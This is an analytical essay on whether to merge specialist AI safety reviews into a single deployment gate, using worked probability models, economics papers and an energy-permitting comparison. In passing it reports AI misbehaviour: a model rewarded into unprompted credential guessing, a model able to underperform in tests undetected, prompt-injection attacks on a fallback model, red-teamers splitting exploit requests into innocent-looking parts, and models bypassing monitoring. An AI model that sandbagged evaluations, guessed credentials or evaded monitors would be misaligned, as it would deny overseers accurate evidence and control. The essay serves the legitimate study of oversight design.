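# What is lost when many specialised AI safety reviews are merged into one deployment gate

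## What the specialist reviews check, and what can be merged

A deployment gate is the decision point that an AI model must pass before its developer releases it or puts it to wider use. The model usually goes through several specialist reviews first, each an assessment of one kind of risk by people trained in that field. Biologists check whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and security engineers check whether it could break into computers. Privacy staff look at what happens to personal information, and alignment researchers test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The developer can give every specialist team the power to block the model, or it can merge the reviews into one process with a single approver, the person or body that decides whether the model passes the gate. This choice affects how fast the developer can decide, how much its reviewers know, and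 whether anyone besides the approver can still block the model.

Frequent releases give developers reason to want one quick answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. By the end of the month, OpenAI had added two more models and a line of always-on agents, called dots, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's account of its tests, published with a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already argued that more frequent releases call for tests that scale, with deeper checks from time to time. It is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them.

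Specialists on such a schedule fear, for their part, that a single approver will let everyone else's approval outweigh their one objection. Either side can be right about a given model. A wrongful approval lets through a model with a serious flaw, and a wrongful hold stops or delays a sound one.

### The four reviews

Biosecurity reviewers check whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, uses two levels of danger. At the lower level, the model significantly helps someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace one of the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. To judge whether it reached either level, Anthropic had experts in virology, biosecurity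 and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared its help to that of a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. The assessment also included automated tests and an exercise that took five PhD-level biologists 16 hours.

Anyone without laboratory training would have missed some of what the panels found. Reviewers caught order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. A security engineer reading the same plan would find it complete and confidently written, but could not tell whether it was dangerous or useless.

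In cybersecurity, software can grade much of the testing. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for the earlier Claude Opus 5, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. Tests like this can raise an alarm quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that a few days of internal results, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in the then unreleased Astra. "Critical" roughly means able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. The full assessment took longer, with weeks of testing before the designation, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber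 Threshold* (2026).

Testing the safeguards is slower and needs people who know how attackers work. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get attack code out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked like ordinary defensive or educational work. In four of those sessions, they got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. A virologist reading those transcripts would probably take them for routine programming.

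Privacy review covers both what the model does with personal information and what the developer does with its users' data. For the model, reviewers must draw distinctions such as the one OpenAI (2025) draws in describing its Privacy Filter tool, between a famous scientist's biography and a private individual's contact details. They can also test whether an agent leaks data. In deliberately difficult workplace simulations, OpenAI found that telling Astra when to stop and ask the user's permission cut its rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data-exfiltration rate went from 4.3% to 4.5%. The overall rate fell slightly, so a reviewer who looked only at that would miss that data exfiltration had not fallen.

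Reviewing the developer's own data handling requires training in data protection law as well as engineering, and a privacy reviewer may object to something the other teams want. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), and has since begun to loosen it. Stored conversations help a misuse team because some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, as OpenAI notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). But the same logs expose a month of confidential material to theft or misuse, a privacy risk that a biosecurity or cyber test would never reveal.

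The labs appear to publish no figures for how long a privacy review takes. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* comes closest, saying that the company took time for more human and automated testing of selected risks before it widened access to that web-browsing agent. Privacy also tends to be handled outside the main safety process. Anthropic lists seven evaluation areas, and privacy is not one of them, although its tests of agents do cover theft of private data. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer that merges only the reviews in its safety framework may therefore leave privacy review separate without deciding to.

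Alignment reviewers study whether the model deceives users, works around restrictions or hides its actions from monitors when nobody has asked it to do harm. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic read hundreds of transcripts manually, ran tens of thousands of machine-generated test conversations, analysed the model's internal activity and searched its training episodes. It put the total at "many person-days of expert time". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access to study a related question, whether the model could automate AI research. The training data showed that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the behaviour had spread to exercises outside that set. A cyber evaluation could easily have missed this unprompted guessing, because it measures how well a model can attack when told to.

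Alignment evidence also depends on how long a model has been in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access. Anthropic rated its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less. A faster gate leaves less time to gather this kind of evidence, even if the same experts do the work.

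### Three degrees of merging

"Merging the reviews" can mean three things. With merged intake, the product team submits one application and follows one timetable. With merged analysis, one team does the assessment. With a merged decision, one decision-maker holds the power to refuse. Governments have faced the same choice with one-stop permitting, which lets an applicant deal with one office instead of several, whether or not the decisions move there too.

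*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in separating risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. The distinction leaves open who should do either job, but it means a developer can merge one without the other. For instance, four teams could contribute to a single safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) while each keeps the right to reject the result.

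The effect of a specialist's objection depends on whether the specialist has a veto or only advises. A specialist with a veto can stop a release, and the approver cannot overrule them. In an advisory review, the approver may accept or reject the specialist's finding, and going ahead despite an objection is called an override.

Four arrangements cover most of the practical choices:

| Arrangement | Intake | Analysis | Decision |
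|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vetoes | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| One timetable with separate vetoes | Merged | Separate | Separate |
| One approver with advisory reviews | Merged | Separate | Merged |
| One team that reviews and decides | Merged | Merged | Merged |

### One model under four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, the product team wants to launch a model on Friday. The cyber, privacy and alignment reviews find no problems. The biosecurity panel reports that the model corrected a mistake that would have stopped a beginner from producing a dangerous pathogen. The panel asks for a stronger filter and a retest, which would take two weeks.

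If each review has its own veto, the launch stops. The product team has filled in four sets of forms and may have waited for three approvals before hearing about the pathogen. The panel has prevented a wrongful approval if it is right, but if it is too cautious, nobody outside it can lift the wrongful hold.

If the four reviews share a timetable but keep separate vetoes, the product team submits one file and all the reviews start on the same day, so the total wait shrinks towards the length of the slowest review. The warning arrives earlier and still stops the launch. The panel gives up very little, but a common deadline makes the slowest team stand out and may push it to finish before it is ready.

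If the reviews are advisory, one approver reads all four reports and decides. OpenAI works roughly this way, with an advisory group that recommends and leadership that approves or rejects. The approver can wait the two weeks, release the model with its biology features switched off, or override the panel and launch on Friday. Much depends on how the approver reads the reports. The three clean reviews contain almost no information about pathogens, so counting them as three votes against one is bad reasoning, but a summary page with three green boxes and one amber makes that mistake easy. The panel's objection at least stays on record, so a later inquiry could find the override.

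If one team both reviews and decides, the outcome depends on who is on the team. A biologist might persuade colleagues in an afternoon, and together they might design a narrower fix that takes three days instead of fourteen. If the biologist has left and a generalist now runs the tests, nobody may raise the warning, because the crucial correction reads like sound laboratory advice. Even if someone does raise it, it can get lost in discussion, because the team issues one conclusion, with no separate finding or override to count.

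### The case for each side

Advocates of merging can argue that separate reviews cause needless delay. Duplicate forms and queues take time without making anyone safer, and a product team may get contradictory instructions from reviewers who never meet. Advocates can also argue that separate vetoes divide responsibility. Each team answers for its own field, but no one answers for the total risk of the release or for the benefits lost by holding back a useful model. A team with a veto can expect blame if it approves a model that causes a disaster and very little if it delays a harmless one, so it always has a reason to say no, while a single approver would have to answer for both mistakes.

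Some risks cross fields, as tests of Fable 5.1 show. When its cyber safeguard flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The security firm Gray Swan tested the system in coding tasks with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. When the older model answered, 9.77% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests directly, and none of the attacks on those worked. The cyber safeguard had therefore sent users to a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, although the switch made no difference on a second Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic also found that the system scored slightly worse on alignment when it could fall back to older models, because they answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

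The findings of one review can also undermine another's evidence. OpenAI warns that a model able to break out of its test environment or bypass monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This is weaker evidence than if Astra had done so unprompted, but a biosecurity team that relies on low test scores still needs to know about it. None of this requires a merged decision. Anthropic detected the fallback problem while still reporting its evaluations area by area. Reviewers need one another's results early enough to act on them, and a shared timetable or some joint analysis can provide that without changing who holds a veto.

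The first argument for keeping the reviews separate is expertise, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Anthropic's 16-hour exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored only marginally higher than the three without, the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But five teams is a very small sample, and they were designing something, whereas a reviewer has to find what is wrong with it. The specialists did keep what Anthropic calls a "modest edge" in finding faults, and noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Elsewhere in its biosecurity testing, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more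 often, while others carried them forward. A merged team of generalists may therefore review most models well but fail on one whose safety depends on a small technical detail.

Independence is a separate argument from expertise, since an expert reviewer can still work for the person who promised the launch date. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught recent incidents that its internal alignment evaluations had not. This supports having a second reviewer, but it does not show that the second reviewer needs a veto. The argument for a veto is about incentives. An approver under pressure to ship has a reason to interpret an ambiguous warning favourably, and a specialist who expects to be overruled may soften the warning before sending it. A specialist with real power to refuse can make the company fix the problem or produce new evidence.

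Five outcomes would help to settle the dispute. Time is the simplest to measure, provided it is counted from submission to decision and includes rework. Wrongful approvals are discovered through incidents, often months later and only if someone traces the harm back to the model. Wrongful holds are harder to count, because there is no record of how a model would have behaved if it had been released. Depth of expertise means whether people trained in each field still design the tests and read the raw results, which an organisation chart may not show. Accountability means whether an outsider can later establish who approved the release, on what evidence and against whose advice.

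## Models of the trade-off between speed and missed risks

Developers do not appear to publish how often their reviewers miss a flaw or object to a sound model, so any numerical comparison of the arrangements has to use invented figures. All the figures in the worked example below are invented. The example shows how the quantities depend on one another and does not estimate how any real lab performs.

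### Four vetoes against one generalist

A developer has four specialists, one each for biosecurity, cybersecurity, privacy and alignment. Each catches 90% of the serious flaws in their own field and none in the others. Each also wrongly objects to 5% of the models that are sound in their field. Their errors are independent, and each can veto deployment.

A model with one serious flaw, say in biosecurity, gets through only if the biosecurity reviewer misses it and none of the other three reviewers objects by mistake. The biosecurity reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, and each of the others has a 95% chance of not objecting by mistake, so the gate stops the flawed model with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.95³ = 91.4%. A sound model gets through only if none of the four reviewers objects, so the gate holds 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of sound models.

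The 91.4% slightly overstates how well the gate works. The biosecurity reviewer accounts for 90 percentage points of it. The other 1.4 come from cases where a colleague stops the model because of a false alarm in another field. The product team would then spend its time on the wrong repair, and the real flaw could still be there when the model came back for review.

Suppose the developer replaces the four with one generalist gate, which catches 70% of flaws in any field and wrongly holds 5% of sound models. If 5% of models have a flaw, then 1,000 submissions contain 50 flawed models and 950 sound ones:

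| | Separate vetoes | Generalist gate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models released, out of 50 | 4.3 | 15.0 |
| Sound models held, out of 950 | 176.2 | 47.5 |

The vetoes prevent 10.7 wrongful approvals and cause 128.7 extra wrongful holds, or about 12 holds for each approval prevented. Separate vetoes therefore do less harm overall if a wrongful approval is more than about 12 times as harmful as a wrongful hold. Almost any estimate of the harm will exceed that ratio if the flaw could help someone start an epidemic, but the harm from a privacy fault that engineers can patch in an afternoon may not.

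Whether vetoes are worth having depends heavily on how common flaws are. If only 1% of models are flawed, a wrongful approval has to be 63 times as bad as a wrongful rejection to justify vetoes. If 20% are flawed, 2.5 times is enough. As a developer's models become more capable, and so more likely to be seriously flawed, vetoes should become more worthwhile even if its reviewers get no better.

The developer could also keep only the biosecurity veto and give the other three fields to the generalist. It would then hold back 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of sound models, about half as many as with four vetoes, and still stop 90.5% of models with a biological flaw.

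### Votes among people who see different things

The general form of this trade-off comes from economics. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examine how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

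If two of the generalists from the example must both approve a model, they stop 1 − 0.3² = 91% of flawed models and hold 9.75% of sound ones. If approval from either is enough, they stop only 0.7² = 49% of flawed models and hold almost no sound ones. This is roughly what happens when a product team can take a refused request to a second office.

On these figures, two generalists with vetoes beat four specialists because they catch nearly as many flaws and hold up about half as many sound models. But this result depends entirely on the generalists' errors being independent, which means the second must be as good at finding the flaws the first missed as at finding any others. Two people without laboratory training are likely to miss the same pathogen correction for the same reason, and if they miss exactly the same 30% of flaws, the second adds nothing to detection.

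A committee can also require more than one approval but less than unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out the best committee size and level of consensus when evaluation is costly. More evaluation improves the decision, but eventually an extra reviewer costs more than the errors they prevent. This makes sense for a committee whose members all judge the same question, but it transfers badly to specialists. If the developer in the example required two objections to stop a release, wrongful holds would fall from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the gate would stop only 12.9% of flawed models. Usually only one reviewer can see the flaw, so a second would have to object by mistake for the gate to stop the release.

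### Advisers, overrides and averages

The developer could instead keep the four specialists as advisers to one approver. If the approver overrides 22% of correct warnings, detection by the relevant specialist falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 70%, about the same as with the generalist gate. Public cases of overrides, such as those at OpenAI and Microsoft, are too few to estimate the real rate.

An approver with good motives could override that often. If flaws are spread evenly across the four fields, 125 of every 10,000 models have a biosecurity flaw. The biosecurity reviewer objects to about 112 of these and mistakenly objects to about 494 of the other 9,875, so more than four in five objections are wrong. An approver who has seen a few dozen of them turn out to be wrong will reasonably consider the reviewer an alarmist. Going by those averages alone, the approver should still uphold every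 objection if a wrongful approval does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a wrongful hold.

Overriding specialists' warnings helps only if the approver can tell good warnings from bad ones. An approver who cannot, and who overrides 22% of both, reduces wrongful holds only from 18.5% to 14.7%. The developer would then be paying four specialists for a generalist's level of detection and keeping most of the delay. To match the generalist gate on delay as well, the approver would have to override about three quarters of the mistaken warnings but still only 22% of the correct ones. An approver who did better than that could outperform both the vetoes and the generalist. This is the best theoretical case for a single decision-maker, and it requires someone who understands four fields well enough to judge the specialists in them.

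Some developers might prefer a formula, such as an average, to an approver's judgement. Suppose four specialists each score a model's risk from 0 to 10, and the gate refuses any model that averages 5 or more. If the biosecurity specialist gives a model 9 and the other three give it 1, the average is 3 and the model passes. Even a 10 for biosecurity would raise the average only to 3.25, so no biological finding could stop the release while the other scores were this low. A rule that refused any model with at least one score of 7 or more would stop it.

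Averaging also gets more lenient as the developer adds reviews. A fifth review that scored 1 would lower the average to 2.6, even though the evidence about pathogens hadn't changed. Giving biosecurity more weight helps, but the developer then has to decide in advance how far a low privacy risk can offset a given biosecurity risk. The simplest fix is to use the highest score, which amounts to giving every field a veto.

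### How much time a single decision can save

The arguments for merging depend heavily on speed, so it matters which part of the merger saves time. Suppose each review takes two weeks on average and review lengths follow an exponential distribution. Many reviews are then short and a few are very long, and a review that has already run for three weeks will take another two weeks on average.

Four reviews that average 2 weeks each take an average of 8 weeks when they run one after another. If they all start on the same day, the developer waits only for the slowest. On average, the first finishes after 2/4 of a week, the second 2/3 of a week later, the third a week after that, and the last two weeks after that. The total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 4.17 weeks. Merged intake therefore nearly halves the wait, and every specialist still has a veto.

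Running the reviews in parallel adds little work for the reviewers. When reviews run in sequence, an early refusal spares the later teams some work, but a sound model still needs 3.7 reviews on average, compared with 4 in parallel. A more serious drawback is that parallel teams cannot build on one another's results. If the alignment team finds in week four that the model can hide its abilities, the biosecurity team may have to start again. The time saved also depends on how much the reviews vary in length. If every review took exactly two weeks, starting them together would cut the wait from eight weeks to two.

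Merging the decision as well saves much less time. An approver who wants to read all four reports still has to wait 4.17 weeks. Deciding after the third report would cut the wait to 2.17 weeks but leave one field unreviewed. If each field is equally likely to come last, detection falls from 90% to 67.5%. It would probably fall further in practice, because reviewers tend to take longer when they have found something strange.

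The approver can also save time by lifting wrongful holds. Suppose each one delays a model by two weeks, like the retest in the hypothetical pathogen case. Four vetoes then delay the average sound model by 0.37 weeks (18.5% of two weeks), and a generalist gate delays it by 0.1 weeks. The difference is about two days, whereas starting the reviews together saved almost four weeks.

An average of two days can hide a few very bad cases, such as a specialist who never lifts an unfounded objection. A single approver would help a great deal in such cases. A rule that a second expert in the same field must confirm any hold longer than a month might also help, and it would leave the decision with people who understand the evidence. Permitting records for energy and infrastructure projects are a better guide than mathematical models to how much of the delay in real approval systems comes from queues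 and how much from refusals.

Merging four parallel reviews into one two-week generalist review saves 2.17 weeks, because the developer does less reviewing.

### Too many people who can say no

A stronger objection to separate vetoes is that their holders may ask for too much. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, study an anticommons, a resource that several people can each stop others from using. Their example is a car park next to a village, with plenty of free parking a mile away. Spaces in the near car park lose value as it fills. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both to park there.

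If *a* is the most any driver would pay, and the number of drivers falls in a straight line as the combined price rises, the first seller's best price is half of what remains of *a* after subtracting the second seller's price. The second seller reasons the same way, so each charges *a*/3. Drivers therefore pay 2*a*/3 in total, whereas a single owner would have charged *a*/2. Both sellers end up worse off because each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its own price.

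With *n* sellers, each charges *a*/(*n* + 1), and the number of cars falls to 1/(*n* + 1) of what it would be if parking were free, approaching zero as *n* grows. A single owner therefore gets half as many cars as free parking would, and four sellers get a fifth as many. Together, the sellers collect 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the value a single owner would, so two sellers lose 11% of it and four lose 36%.

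Each specialist reviewer can ask for one more test or a stronger filter without considering what the others have already requested. The worked example leaves out this drawback because its specialists only say yes or no.

The comparison has limits, some of which Buchanan and Yoon point out. Officials who issue permits may not be trying to maximise what they collect, and the law may let them refuse only with cause. More importantly for a deployment gate, no car in the example is dangerous, so keeping one out never does any good. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that environmental authorities have prevented some harmful development as well as useful development. They also note that the sellers could reach the efficient price if they trusted each other enough to agree on it. Specialists who drew up one joint list of required tests would be doing something similar, and could keep their vetoes. But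 Buchanan and Yoon warn that a "genuine zealot" may not respond to any offer of compensation, and a reviewer who cares about only one risk may be hard to bargain with.

Vetoes also affect how the people under review behave. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that can improve a regulation through effort, only some of which its overseer can observe. The overseer can only veto. The threat of a veto can raise the quality of the regulation, but the agency puts too much of its effort into work the overseer can observe and too little into the rest. In an AI lab, a product team facing four vetoes might produce excellent test reports and neglect how the model behaves in its second month of use. A specialist who worked with the team every day would see more of its effort, which is an argument for joint analysis.

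### Who has a reason to look

The worked example treats the 90% and the 70% as fixed, but how hard reviewers look depends on what the organisation rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. If the employer rewards one task more generously, the worker shifts attention to it from the others. The paper's example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics say leads teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

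The employer cannot simply reward every task, because pay that depends on a noisy measure makes the worker's income depend on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that. Incentives therefore become more expensive as the measure gets worse. When one task is very hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage, because rewarding the measurable task would draw attention away from the other one.

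The alternative is to divide the work. In their formal model, the employer does best to give the hardest-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easiest to another, even if the two are equally skilled. The employer can then strongly reward the measurable job without harming the other. A release team has a similar mix of tasks, since meeting a launch date is easy to measure and finding every flaw is not. If one team did both jobs and was praised for speed, the 70% would gradually fall.

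Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that their model assumes the employer can split the work however it likes and that measurement errors in different tasks are unrelated. It also leaves out the possibility that doing one task makes another easier, which is the main reason for having alignment and cyber reviewers work together. Their fixed-wage result also suggests a remedy short of separating the reviews. A merged team would have much less reason to neglect the slow work if its pay and promotion did not depend on the launch date.

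*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for keeping investigators apart. Organisations often find it easier to reward people for the decision that follows from their evidence than for how hard they looked. Suppose an approver will release a model fully if there is good evidence only of safety, hold it if there is good evidence only of danger, and choose a limited preview if there is good evidence of both or neither. Investigating each side takes work and succeeds half the time.

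Suppose the company asks one investigator to look for evidence both for release and for a hold, and rewards that person whenever the evidence moves the decision away from the preview. Investigating one side earns the reward half the time. Investigating both sides also earns it half the time, because a quarter of the time both searches succeed and cancel out, and a quarter of the time both fail. A self-interested investigator will therefore skip the second search. If the company instead assigns a separate advocate to each side, each wins a quarter of the time by searching and never without searching, so both have a reason to search.

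This supports having separate specialists and a single decision-maker, since advocates need someone to persuade. It doesn't directly support vetoes, but it does show how overrides can do damage beyond the releases they affect. An approver who ignores 22% of correct warnings also removes 22% of the reward for finding them. If the specialists responded by searching less hard and caught 80% of flaws instead of 90%, the share of flaws both caught and acted on would fall from 70% to 62%. Advocates also have a reason to exaggerate, so the approver must be able to recognise exaggeration.

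### Backups that fail together

Merging can also remove useful duplication. The classic defence of duplication in government is Landau's 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that overlap between offices, which administrators tend to treat as waste, can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. He wrote that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" produce "geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).

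The political scientist Jonathan Bendor made the same point with car brakes, in an example that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each brake circuit independently fails one time in ten, two circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

Redundancy in this sense would require a second specialist in each field, such as a second biologist, because specialists in different fields do not back each other up. Doubling every specialist in the example would stop 99.3% of flawed models, but it would also hold 33.7% of sound ones, since any of eight people could then object by mistake. Perfect reliability is out of reach in any case, because the mathematical result on building a completely reliable system from unreliable parts needs an infinite number of parts, and so an infinite budget, as Sah (1991)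 points out.

Landau's arithmetic also assumes that the backups fail independently. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined the proposal to add guards at American nuclear sites and explained how extra protection can make a site less safe. One danger is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables everything at once. In his example, an extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy, the plane would crash 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three.

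Reviewers can share a blind spot even if they don't make each other's work worse. Suppose half of a biologist's misses have a cause that would mislead any biologist, such as a model that deliberately does badly on dangerous questions. Adding a second biologist then reduces the miss rate from 10% to 5.3%, rather than to the 1% expected if their misses were independent, and adding more biologists can't bring it below 5%. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, so this concern is not only theoretical. All four teams rely on test results, so a model that hid its abilities could get past several of them at once. Hiring more people to read the same scores would not help, but a different kind of evidence, such as analysis of the model's internal activity, might.

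Shared errors do not always hurt. If all four specialists wrongly objected to the same 5% of sound models, perhaps because the same odd but harmless behaviour worried them, separate vetoes would block only 5% of sound models, instead of the 18.5% they would block if the errors were independent. Related misses also make no difference when a model has a single flaw, because only one specialist could have caught it. They matter when a model has several flaws, or when the developer counts on one team to catch what another overlooked.

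People can also become less careful when they know there is a backup, which Sagan calls social shirking. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of flaws will together catch 99%, but if each becomes less careful and catches only 68%, together they will catch slightly less than one careful reviewer working alone. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal paper that builds on Sagan, shows that such free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable even with an unlimited budget.

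Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, uses a formal model to study when duplication is useful if agencies have aims of their own. A political leader chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies choose their policies or how much effort to make. Duplication can help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies'. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, and free-riding can make several agencies less effective than one. By this reasoning, a board that worried about its reviewers' loyalty to the product team would gain more from a second review than a board that already trusted one of its reviewers.

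Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms for a guarded site whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Common-mode error, here guards secretly working for the attackers, was enough to make hiring backfire. Shirking made the damage worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the site more exposed to common-mode error.

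The simulated backfire depends on assuming that the site's capacity to supervise its guards stays the same as their number grows. Other researchers thought Sagan had overstated the dangers, or doubted that guards count as redundant parts, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that people affect one another's performance in ways that machine parts do not, and thought the same problem arises almost anywhere managers must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

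## One-stop permitting for energy and infrastructure projects

A company that wants to build a wind farm in the United States may need a land-use permit from a county, a water-quality certificate from a state board, a wildlife permit and a federal wetlands permit. Each office has its own forms and timetable, and any of them may be able to stop the project. Some states have tried to speed this up by moving most of the decisions to a single body. The federal government has mostly left decisions with its existing agencies and asked them to share a timetable.

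Applicants in these systems seem to lose much more time to waiting than to refusals. *Outcomes and timelines for state-based energy facility permitting in the United States* (Nilson, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined 460 wind and solar projects that went through state-level permitting in 19 states. The states approved 90% of them, most within about a year of entering the process. The approval rate excludes projects that developers never proposed because they expected them to be rejected. It also excludes undecided cases, of which Maryland alone had 34, according to Inside Climate News' *Ohio Is Where Wind and Solar Projects Go to Die*.

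No one yet knows whether state offices decide faster than local ones. pv magazine USA's *Most state-permitted U.S. solar and wind projects in 19 states* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that poor data would severely limit a comparable study of local permits. The closest available evidence is a small study, *Permitting and siting of wind and solar in Massachusetts* by Baillargeon, Katz and colleagues (2026), which found 42 locally permitted projects and complete records for 26. Sixteen of the 26 got permits, and a decision took 250 days on average. Local boards there were somewhat faster than the typical state office and approved a smaller share of projects, but the projects may have been quite different.

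### Four states that changed who decides

The fullest comparison of recent state reforms is Houtan Moaveni's *Gap Analysis of Permitting Reforms in California, Illinois, New York, and Washington* (2026). He wrote it for the consultancy Grid Strategies, with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, and drew on interviews, permit records and legal documents. He was executive director of New York's siting office in spring 2024 (RTO Insider, *Audit Faults NY Renewables Office on Speed of Reviews*, 2024), so he is partly judging his own work when he ranks New York as the clearest success of the four.

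| State | Who decides after the reform | What stays outside | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | One state office | Federal permits, some road and utility approvals, local building and fire codes | About 3 years to a complete application, then 8 months |
| California | The state energy commission, if the developer opts in | Water, coastal, air, state-land and toxic-substance agencies; access to local roads | After a complete application, 265 days in one case and over 650 in another |
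| Washington | The governor, on a council's recommendation, if the developer opts in | Federal permits, tribal treaty rights, land rights | 2 to 4 years for several large projects |
| Illinois | The county, which must approve any project that meets state standards | Road use, drainage, nearby towns' zoning, wildlife and federal reviews | No overall figure |

### New York's siting office

New York had already merged the decision before its latest reform. From 2011, a state board ruled on all new power plants of 25 megawatts or more, and had to do so within 12 months of receiving a complete application. By early 2020 it had approved only a handful of renewable projects, none of them operating, and one wind farm had waited eight years. Developers first had to agree with the state's agencies on which studies to do. Without an agreement, developers had to do every study that any agency wanted,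 much as the drivers in Buchanan and Yoon's car park had to pay every seller.

In April 2020 the legislature gave the job to a new Office of Renewable Energy Siting. It has 60 days to check whether an application is complete and normally a year after that to decide. Within its first year it published standard conditions on matters such as noise, distance from houses and protecting bats and wetlands, so developers could design for them from the start. It can waive a local law it considers unreasonably burdensome given the state's climate targets. It grants trial-style hearings only on disputes that could change the outcome, and has granted few.

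The state's specialists in wildlife, farmland and historic sites stayed in their own departments and now advise the office, so New York closely resembles one approver with advisory reviews. Moaveni doesn't count how often the office has overruled them. Much of the consultation is not public, so a local group may not know that anyone has raised a problem with a habitat. When the office's staff recommended waiving a town's law, they sometimes explained only that they had decided "based upon the record in this case", and the town had to guess which argument had persuaded them. Moaveni also sees early signs that consulting the specialist departments is starting to cause new delays.

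The office has issued more permits than the old board did. By its own account, it approved more capacity in its first three years than the board had in nine, and by early 2026 it had issued 30 final permits. Moaveni says its decisions have withstood judicial scrutiny, though he does not say how many lawsuits there were. Some of the early permits relied on work done under the old system, because developers had transferred dozens of half-finished applications to the office. Inside Climate News reports an approval rate of 91% for 43 New York projects, but that sample includes projects from before the office existed.

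It is much harder to establish whether each project moves faster. The state comptroller audited 15 projects, of which 14 had received permits, and National Law Review's *Delays in Renewable Energy Siting in New York* (2024) summarises the results. The average time from first filing to permit was 1,333 days, or nearly 3.7 years. It took about three years to reach a complete application and another eight months to get a decision. Moaveni cites the same audit for a figure of 3.7 years but presents it as the average under the old board, so the same number has been used for both the old process and the new one.

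The 1,333-day average probably mixes time under the old system with time under the new office. The audit covered April 2020 to July 2023, about 1,200 days, so the average must include time from before the office existed. The National Law Review account gives only one separate figure for the old system, a maximum of five years, which can't be compared with an average. The eight-month figure is more reliable because it falls within the one-year legal limit and measures work that the new office did itself.

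### California's optional fast route

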